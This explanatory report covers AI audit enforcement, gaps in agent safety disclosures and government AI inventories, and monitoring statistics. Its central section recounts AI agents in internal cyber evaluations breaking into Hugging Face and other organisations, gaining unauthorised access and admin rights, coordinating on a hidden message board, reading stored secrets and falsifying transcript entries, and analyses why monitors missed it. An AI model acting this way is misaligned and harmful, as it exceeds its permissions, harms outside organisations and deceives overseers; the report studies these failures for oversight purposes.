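Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and training, and more thorough reviews with technical help from the Office of Technology and Innovation. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out such audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement.)

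These changes could help each check detect more violations, but DCWP declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to study why there were so few complaints or to fully investigate all 17 potential violations the Comptroller had found, so nobody is likely to establish how many of them were real.

The promises are better documented than any results. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page linked to an online complaint form and listed the violations people could report. It still offered the 2023 rule. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees but doesn't change which employers must publish an audit.

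### What a violation costs on average

Missed violations also weaken the incentive to comply. An employer that uses an unaudited tool can expect to pay, on average,

chance of inspection × sensitivity of the inspection × fine

If there is a 4% chance each year that somebody calls 311 about an employer, and three-quarters of such calls never reach the agency, the chance of an inspection falls to 1%. The fine depends on how many days of use the agency can prove and chooses to charge. It is $375 for one day. For a full year of daily use, it would be $546,225 if the agency charged every day and applied the higher amounts from the second day onwards. Wright and colleagues give a theoretical maximum of $547,500, which is $1,500 for each of 365 days.

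| Chance of inspection in a year | Sensitivity | Expected penalty if one day is charged | If every day is charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 17 | $0.22 | $320 |
| 1% | 80% | $3 | $4,400 |
| 10% | 1 in 17 | $2.20 | $3,200 |
| 10% | 80% | $30 | $43,700 |

If getting and publishing an audit costs $20,000 (an illustrative figure), an employer that cares only about money would comply only in the last case, and only if it expected to be fined for every day. The full fine outweighs the $20,000 only if the chance of inspection multiplied by the sensitivity exceeds 3.7%. DCWP would have to inspect 62% of such employers every year at a sensitivity of one in 17, but only 4.6% at a sensitivity of 80%. It already has the workbook and access to the technical office, so improving the reviews is probably cheaper than doing 13 times as many.

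Employers with the most biased tools have the least reason to comply. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them, and a federal case or private lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. If that risk adds $50,000 to the expected cost of publishing, the agency would have to inspect 16% of employers a year, instead of 4.6%, to make compliance worthwhile, assuming inspections catch 80% of violations. The same fine might persuade employers with fair tools to publish but not those with biased ones.

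DCWP's method of choosing the 32 companies made this worse, because publishing an audit exposed a company to review, while an employer that published nothing could be inspected only if somebody complained. Selecting employers at random from everyone hiring in the city, and asking each to show how it uses its software, would give employers that publish nothing the same chance of inspection as the rest. It would also produce the first estimate of how many employers the law covers.

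It is less clear whether DCWP could compel employers to answer. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. Employers also respond to the risk they perceive, which may be higher than the actual risk. DLA Piper has told employers that they may face more frequent investigations and higher penalties, so some may pay for an audit even if DCWP never contacts them.

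## AI agents and government tools with no published tests

New York City employers must publish an audit of any covered hiring tool they use, but developers of AI agents mostly decide for themselves what to publish about safety, and many publish nothing. Government bodies also use some AI systems that are missing from their own public lists.

### How the AI Agent Index chose its 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, released by Staufer, Feng and colleagues in February 2026, records what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. The team used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, compared the list with other directories, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI.

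To qualify, an agent had to carry out complex, general-purpose tasks with little supervision and be able to change things on a computer, not just read them. The public had to be able to use it without programming skills. It also needed a large following, or a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety and transparency initiatives. The 30 chosen agents are 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 platforms that companies use to build agents for office work.

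Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, and a second researcher reviewed each entry. They used only public information and ran no tests of their own. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something didn't exist.

The team then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. Developers can still send corrections through an online form. A company with unpublished test results could therefore easily have mentioned them, but its failure to reply doesn't confirm that the entry was right.

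The 30 agents in the Index are not a random sample. One directory the team consulted lists over 600 agents, and smaller developers may publish more or less than well-known ones. The Index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, which outsiders know even less about.

### What the developers published

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They include the results of safety evaluations, testing by third parties, known incidents, and whether the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Across all the agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other 1,110 fields. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one.

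Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a published safety report) about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the 13 agents that the AI Agent Index website classes as having frontier levels of autonomy, only the same four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent.

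Some counts have changed since the first release. In February, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350, with browser agents missing the most safety information. The later paper reports 227 empty fields, and the office platforms now have the most missing safety information, with 66% of their safety fields empty compared with 60% for browser agents. The five browser agents have only 40 safety fields in total, so a few revised entries can change the ranking.

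An empty field may mean that the developer never tested the agent, or that it did and kept the results private. HubSpot, which sells a platform for building office agents, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its system, but HubSpot doesn't publish the methods or results. For Perplexity's Comet, the team found no safety evaluation or third-party testing of the agent, and it couldn't tell from public documents whether Perplexity had run any.

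Other developers publish tests of the underlying language model but not of the agent built on it. Developers of most of the chat assistants rely on these model tests. The Index doesn't count them as evidence about the agent, so an agent's entry can have an empty field even though the model has a long safety report.

### Why a test of the model does not cover the agent

A typical safety benchmark scores a model's single answers, but in an agent the model works in a loop. It chooses a tool, such as a browser or a database, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as new text. The model then chooses the next step.

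Much of the text the model receives therefore comes from strangers instead of the user. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet could follow instructions hidden in a web page as if the user had given them, an attack known as prompt injection. A system could get a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only typed requests and still be vulnerable to this attack.

A long task also gives the model many chances to go wrong. Suppose, generously, that the 1% bound from 300 prompts without a failure applied to each step an agent takes. A task of 50 independent steps could still go wrong 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

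An agent's permissions determine how much harm its mistakes can do. An employee can ignore a chatbot's mistaken advice to delete a customer's records, but an agent with access to the database can delete them itself. HubSpot's customers choose which tools an agent may use and whether a person must approve its actions. Ten tools that can each be switched on or off allow 1,024 combinations, before counting the approval settings. HubSpot can't anticipate every way customers will use its agents, and customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give regulators and buyers false assurance.

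Testing the underlying models is still useful, because almost all the agents in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A serious flaw in one of these could affect many agents, and evaluators can look for it by testing a few models. A flaw in a model is a good reason to suspect every agent built on it, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that those agents are safe.

### How many of the 30 could fail

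Suppose a regulator chose one safety test for all 30 agents, and the seven with some information about third-party testing would pass it. Between 0% and 77% of the 30 agents would then fail, depending on how many of the other 23 passed.

Even this range may be too narrow. The same paper reports documented third-party testing for only three agents: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex. The other four may have only a mention of a test, as HubSpot does.

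| Evidence that counts as a test | Agents with it | Share that could fail if all of those pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any information about third-party testing | 7 of 30 | 0–77% |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 of 30 | 0–90% |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 | 0–87% |
| A safety evaluation of the agent, among the most autonomous | 4 of 13 | 0–69% |

The bounds assume that every published test was passed, which the Index doesn't state. They also don't show what is likely. It would be surprising if all 23 agents failed, or if none did, but the public record doesn't rule out either.

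A small amount of testing would narrow the range. If the regulator picked ten of the 23 agents at random and all ten passed, it could be 95% confident that at most four of the other 13 would fail, which would lower the upper end of the range from 77% to 13%. This calculation would not hold if the developers chose the ten.

### Whether silence is a bad sign

Economists have a standard argument that an unpublished result is probably a poor one. If agents' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers assume that any agent without a published score is average, then developers whose agents score above 50 gain by publishing. The remaining agents average 25, so developers whose agents score above 25 publish too, and this continues until only the worst scores are unpublished.

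The argument works only if every developer has a score and buyers know that every developer has one. If some developers never ran a test, a developer with a bad result can pass for one that didn't run it. Publishing must also have few drawbacks for the developer, but a detailed report may help attackers or competitors. Buyers also have to care about the score and be able to compare it with others. Staufer and colleagues found that the office platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates, which may be what their customers ask for.

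Because 25 of the 30 agents have no published internal results, the lack of results is also weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose 12 of the 30, or 40%, would do badly on a safety test. Even if all 12 were among the 25 without published results, they would make up only 48% of that group. Learning that an agent's developer has published no results can therefore raise the probability that the agent would do badly by at most a fifth.

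A missing test result is more informative when the developer usually publishes its results. If a company tests every product and publishes nine in ten of its good results but only one in ten of its bad ones, a missing result multiplies the odds of a bad one by nine. Auditors of hiring tools in New York City have said that their clients sometimes hold back bad results. Staufer and colleagues suspect a mild form of "safety washing" because developers publish capability scores more readily than safety evidence. That criticism of the industry seems fair, but it doesn't show which of the agents without published tests are dangerous.

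### New York's incomplete lists

Government auditors can question staff and demand records, so they can sometimes establish that nobody ran a test. In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of AI at four state agencies. Werner (2025), in *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, reported that none of the four had regularly audited its systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. DiNapoli (2025), in *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems*, wrote that one agency, which verifies people's identities by voice, had never tested the software's accuracy. The AI Agent Index's term for this is "None" rather than "None found".

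The audit also showed how a system can go unlisted. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reported that the state had no inventory of its AI at the time. One agency had a facial recognition system that met the state's definition of AI, but its officials didn't think of facial recognition as AI, and the agency told the auditors that it used none.

New York State published its first AI inventory on 30 December 2025. It lists 19 programs from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The state's technology office hasn't independently validated the entries, according to a disclaimer, and its director told legislators that the list was probably smaller than it should be.

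Zou searched other public sources for AI programs and found several that were missing from the inventory. They include the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010, a threat monitor used by the State Police, software that monitors and trains child-welfare caseworkers, and chatbots in at least seven county social services departments. Counting each county's chatbot separately, that makes ten missing systems. If all ten belong in the inventory, it covers at most 19 of 29 systems, or about two-thirds. The true coverage could be far lower, because Zou could find only systems that somebody had already publicised.

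Some omissions may be legitimate. Agencies can ask the state to withhold a program for safety or privacy reasons, and the inventory leaves out purely internal tools. But the state hasn't disclosed how many programs it withheld, so readers can't tell whether a missing system was kept secret or forgotten.

New York City's list has a similar weakness. In a follow-up audit on 27 August 2026, the Comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city's technology office had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city still has no complete inventory, relies on agencies to report their own tools, and makes some risk assessments voluntary.

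A city spokesman replied that the annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI. Nobody can tell what share of the tools the report covers without an independent estimate of the total.

### Blanks in the federal inventory

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells US federal agencies to list AI at every stage from development to retirement, including AI bought from contractors. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses and classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning the AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more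 than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risks.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tabulation of the government's file, breaks down the answers for all 445 uses. Agencies reported that they had completed pre-deployment testing for 45 and were still testing 82. They gave no answer for the other 318. Agencies could therefore have tested anywhere from 10% of the systems, if they had completed none of the tests left blank, to 82%, if they had completed all of them. Some of the blanks may concern tests that weren't yet due, because the 445 include systems that agencies hadn't yet put into use.

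Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test and monitor their high-impact systems or stop using them. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the 445, then filled in the risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which together have 169, had posted no update when FedScoop published its article.

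Other agencies changed the status of their systems. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, which is reasonable if they weren't ready. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact, so the testing requirement no longer applied to them. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, including some in Justice Department law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. New York City employers can similarly avoid the hiring law by giving the software slightly less weight in their decisions.

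Staff who have run checks may be unable to prove it. In September 2026, the Treasury's inspector general for tax reported on five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment. Staff said they had checked data quality for all five, but only one had records of the testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS promised to complete the missing assessments by November.

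The same case raises doubts about the public list. AI Analytics counts 129 AI uses for the whole Treasury, four of them high-impact. The IRS, only one part of the Treasury, listed 225 uses in its own inventory in December 2025, and the inspector general examined five high-impact ones. The public file may combine some uses or omit others, so a researcher who sampled from it could miss systems that the IRS knows about.

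The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found in 2026 that 73 of 82 AI uses lacked the security authorisation that the department's own rules require. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* reports that the auditors couldn't verify the inventory because it relied entirely on annual self-reporting. The figure therefore covers only systems that staff reported, and unreported systems are probably even less likely to have an authorisation.

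These problems are not new. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories for 2022. GAO (2026) also found that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, although the requirements date back to 2020.

### Which laws require tests or monitoring

The European Union's AI Act goes further than voluntary disclosure. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate the models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines.

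Article 55 would fill few of the gaps in the AI Agent Index. It applies to the model, so a company that builds an agent on someone else's model may have no duty under it to test the finished product. It also doesn't require developers to publish their results, so the Index could still have no results to list for a developer that complies fully.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life after release and use the findings to manage its risks. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

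Article 55 of the EU AI Act refers to protocols that reflect the state of the art, and Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risk, but neither sets a number of checks, a level of coverage or a detection probability. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, notes that the EU has made monitoring compulsory while NIST finds no validated methods or agreed metrics for it. Gauci expects technical standards and clearer guidance will have to fill this gap. Until they do, a provider that makes 30 checks a year can argue that this is proportionate, and a regulator has no set figure to compare it with.

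The US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, but lets them decide how much testing to do.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but an annual schedule does not determine how likely an audit is to find a failure. If a system fails in 1% of uses, an audit with 30 random checks has a 26% chance of finding a failure. A rule could specify the failure rate that an audit must be able to detect and the probability of detecting it, as plant inspectors already do for pests.

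## The OpenAI agent incident of July 2026 and the gaps in its monitoring

The AI Agent Index leaves out agents that developers use only internally. OpenAI described its monitoring of such agents in unusual detail after that monitoring failed. Agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026.

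### The signals before the break-in

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking evaluation and advise that there is no need to stop the run |
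| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down a shared software service. Staff find that agents had gained administrator rights over it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Another security alert leads staff to the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

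OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover its own role. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By the time OpenAI noticed its role, the threat was under control and the FBI knew about it, according to sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

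In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should have" instead of "could have".

### Four steps at which evidence can be lost

Evidence of a harmful run prevents nothing unless four steps succeed. The company has to record what the agent did, a person or a program has to read the record, the reader has to recognise the harm, and somebody has to act. The chance of stopping a harmful run is the product of four probabilities, each calculated for the runs that got through the step before:

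recorded × read × recognised × acted on

Suppose a company records 95% of its harmful runs, reads 10% of those records, recognises the harm in 90% of the ones it reads and acts on half of the cases it recognises. It then stops 4.3% of harmful runs. Recognising 99% of the harm in the records it reads would raise this to only 4.7%, while reading every record would raise it to 43%.

OpenAI recorded most of what its agents did but had trouble with the other three steps. In late May and on 27 June, people saw something wrong, but the runs continued. The decision to continue in June may have seemed reasonable at the time, because the alert was about agents scanning a network, which a hacking test gives them a reason to do. An alert is less informative when the permitted work looks so much like an attack.

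On 5 July, staff found a serious security breach. They repaired the faults behind it, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board. The internal team had identified the board in May, as had the responders to the June alert, but nobody had told the people who decided whether the evaluations could resume.

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI kept those records. The main failure from 8 July until the break-in was that no monitor was checking them.

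The alert on 19 July got through all four steps, but about five and a half hours passed before staff began stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

### Which monitors ran where

Many AI models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check this reasoning and the agent's actions for signs of cheating or sabotage. Before the incident, monitoring coverage varied by workload.

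| Workload | Monitoring and guardrails |
|---|---|
| Customer products | Classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional review of risky actions by a second model |
| Internal coding agents | Reasoning monitors on "a significant majority" of use |
| Training runs for the most advanced models | Reasoning monitors on "many" runs |
| The July cyber evaluations | Network security alerts, but no reasoning monitors and none of the customer guardrails |

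OpenAI had turned off the classifiers because they would have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure. A monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning would not have changed their scores, so the purpose of the test doesn't explain why there wasn't one. OpenAI says this was because it had concentrated this kind of monitoring on internal coding rather than research workloads.

OpenAI would not have needed to read everything. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

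If there were 30,000 agents, a random sample of 100 transcripts from the whole period would have had a 91% chance of including one of the 700. Sampling would have been less likely to give an early warning, because only about 50 agents had joined the board in the first few hours, and a sample of the same size would have had a 15% chance of including one. Many transcripts also run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so staff would have needed software to read them.

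### The claim that production guardrails would have caught it

OpenAI says that the guardrails on its customer products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The claim is retrospective, since OpenAI tested those guardrails on the evaluation and on records of the incident after it knew what had happened. It cites results for three of them:

- The classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers in the evaluation. But the evaluation consists of hacking tasks, so they would presumably have flagged agents that stuck to their assignment too.
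- With the standing instructions and software from a customer product, agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task "can drop" to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is evidence about prevention rather than detection, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.
- The second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't say alongside this result how many runs it tested.

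OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitors it had deployed by August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the most relevant of the claims, because such monitors could have run during the evaluation without interfering with it.

However, the August system differs from the one OpenAI had in July. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what it learned in the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it has an advantage on these records that it would not have on a new kind of misbehaviour. A fairer test would freeze the monitor's settings, then run it on a mix of harmful and harmless runs from other periods and count both its misses and its false alarms. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the claim.

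An earlier page might not have prevented the break-in either. Staff had received an alert two weeks before it and let the evaluation continue.

### Why most alerts can be false

The false-alarm rate matters because harmful runs are usually rare. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alerts, or about one in 112, point to a harmful run.

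The share of alerts that are real is called the precision. If a fraction *p* of runs is harmful, the monitor's sensitivity is *s* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then

precision = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

If each alert takes half an hour to check, staff would spend about 5,000 hours finding the 90 harmful runs. People who have dismissed a hundred false alerts in a row may well dismiss the real one too. A monitor that caught every harmful run would barely help, since only one alert in 101 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make almost half of the alerts real. Sending every flagged run to a second monitor with the original error rates would work nearly as well, making 45% of the final alerts real, if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes.

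Harm was much more common in the July evaluation. If 700 of 30,000 agents joined the attack, the original monitor would flag about 630 of them and 293 harmless agents, so 68% of its alerts would be correct. A sudden cluster of alerts from one evaluation would also have been hard to dismiss. Low precision is therefore a weak reason to leave those runs unmonitored, although it is an obstacle to monitoring everything a company does.

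### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues access to its offices for six days over three visits. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. The three investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work does not confirm what OpenAI says about its guardrails.

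On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can show how the attackers behaved, but it tends to leave out agents that declined to take part. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had interacted with the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially revised their findings after both return visits.

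The wider set supports the estimate that about 700 of 1,200 board users joined the attack. It provides little evidence about agents that never found the board. It also doesn't show what share of all agents took part, which would be 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 1.4% if it launched 50,000.

To check whether transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. At the usual confidence level, a sample of 100 supports a figure above 95% only if at most one message could not be traced. The check also can't reveal agents that communicated elsewhere, though the investigators think those agents sent only a small minority of the messages.

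Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and roughly 7% contained entries that agents had falsified. Investigators found only falsifications that were small tests and easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, but accepted no payment. Routine monitoring would need much less analysis per run.

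OpenAI could also remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, which says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. One reader discussing the report on the forum LessWrong found the restrictions surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had widened access twice.

### Two cases that took longer to discover

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations, starting in April. In August, OpenAI learned from a review of its agents' activity that an agent researching health spending had gained unauthorised access on 18 June to a statistics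 portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

| Case | Days until the developer found it | Days until it told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (from 11 July) | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach (April) | 85–114 | 88–117 |
| Medicare portal (18 June) | 44–74 | 84 |

The ranges are needed because the exact dates are missing. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the delay came from not looking for them earlier. It acknowledges that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

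In its review, Anthropic found breaches in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have had about a 1.3% chance of including one of the six. The monitor from the earlier example would have caught five or six of them, but it would also have raised about 1,410 false alarms. Searching every record was therefore much more useful here than reading a small sample would have been, although Anthropic's count includes only the breaches that its search could recognise.

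In the Medicare case, OpenAI first notified the government on 10 September, ten to 40 days after discovering the incident. It sent the notice by email to a public mailbox, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Services Australia, which runs the portal, passed the notice to the national cyber security centre on 15 September. Officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until a technical briefing the following week, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

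The harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that, according to OpenAI, the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The government's systems had also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why.

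### Duties that begin at release

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, so it did not cover this model. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and a regulator might argue that the duty covers that model's part in the attack.

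A rule that applies only after a model's release doesn't cover the period when a developer tests its newest models with some guardrails switched off. To learn about that testing, outsiders depend on what the company volunteers or investigators can compel it to hand over. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 US states had told the company to preserve its documents.

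### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI announced changes to its monitoring on 26 August. Some were already in effect, while others were still in development.

| Change | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Required; some research workloads still needed upgrades before they could resume |
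| Alerts that page staff at any hour | In use for the most severe alerts |
| A pause unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In effect |
| Automatic shutdown of evaluations if staff don't respond | In development |
| A tool to stop any type of evaluation across the company | In development |
| Rules on which behaviour staff must escalate | In development |

The 30-minute rule reverses the default from 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. It could cause many unnecessary pauses if most severe alerts are false and staff can't clear them in time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, so a severe alert should lead to a pause within about an hour. That hour doesn't include the time before the monitor detects anything, which was the longer delay in July.

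OpenAI is the only source for these statuses. By late September it had also announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models act without authorisation, according to National Herald. To judge whether the new monitoring works, an outsider would need to know what share of runs it covers, how often it raises false alarms, and how long staff take to stop a run.

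## Audits that choose each check from the last result

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in revised their findings twice as they saw more transcripts. Many auditors work this way on purpose, looking at a few results, following up anything suspicious and stopping when they are satisfied. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often label only 10 to 50 cases because expert labels are slow and expensive. The paper proposes a way to draw valid conclusions from such an audit.

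An ordinary significance test assumes that the auditor decided in advance how many checks to make. Suppose a system exactly meets a target of 80% acceptable answers. An auditor who makes 20 random checks and rejects the system if at least eight fail will wrongly reject it about 3% of the time. If she instead runs a test at the 5% significance level after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 checks and stops at the first significant result, she will wrongly reject it about 9% of the time. If she tests after every check and sets no limit on the number of checks, she is certain to reject it eventually.

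### The two hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues don't ask how well the system does on average. They ask whether it has a failure mode, meaning a subgroup of uses that is reasonably common (at least 5% of the total in their experiments) and in which the system's average score is below the target. They test two hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** no subgroup of that size falls below the target.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a set budget of checks, the auditor's strategy will settle on subgroups that fall below the target.

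Rejecting the model's hypothesis means that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's means that the system has passed this particular audit. The two hypotheses can't both be true, because an auditor can't find a failure mode that doesn't exist, but both are false if the system has a failure mode that the auditor would never find.

### A bet that cannot grow on average

To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor starts with a stake of 1. Before each check, she picks a subgroup and bets that the system's accuracy there is below the target. She then checks a random case from that subgroup. Suppose the target is 80% and she bets on 60%. A failure is twice as likely at 60% accuracy as at 80% (40% against 20%), so each failure doubles her stake. A success is three-quarters as likely (60% against 80%), so each success multiplies her stake by 0.75. After each check, her stake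 equals the likelihood ratio between the two accuracies, given the results so far.

If the system's accuracy in the subgroup is exactly 80%, one check multiplies the stake on average by

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

At 90% accuracy, the average is 0.875. So if every subgroup meets the target, the stake can't grow on average, whichever subgroups she picks and whenever she stops. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-process, which means its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true.

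This is why a stake of 20 is strong evidence. Suppose the auditor stops when her stake reaches 20, and let *P* be the chance that it ever does. Her expected final stake is then at least 20 × *P*. If the hypothesis is true, her expected final stake can't exceed 1, so *P* is at most 5%. The general result is Ville's inequality. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) recommends it for deployed systems, which people may audit, update or stop using at any time. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces the approach to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins.

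With these odds, the auditor can reject the target as soon as she reaches any row of this table.

| Failures | Within this many checks | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 20.3 |
| 7 | 13 | 22.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 25.6 |
| 9 | 20 | 21.6 |

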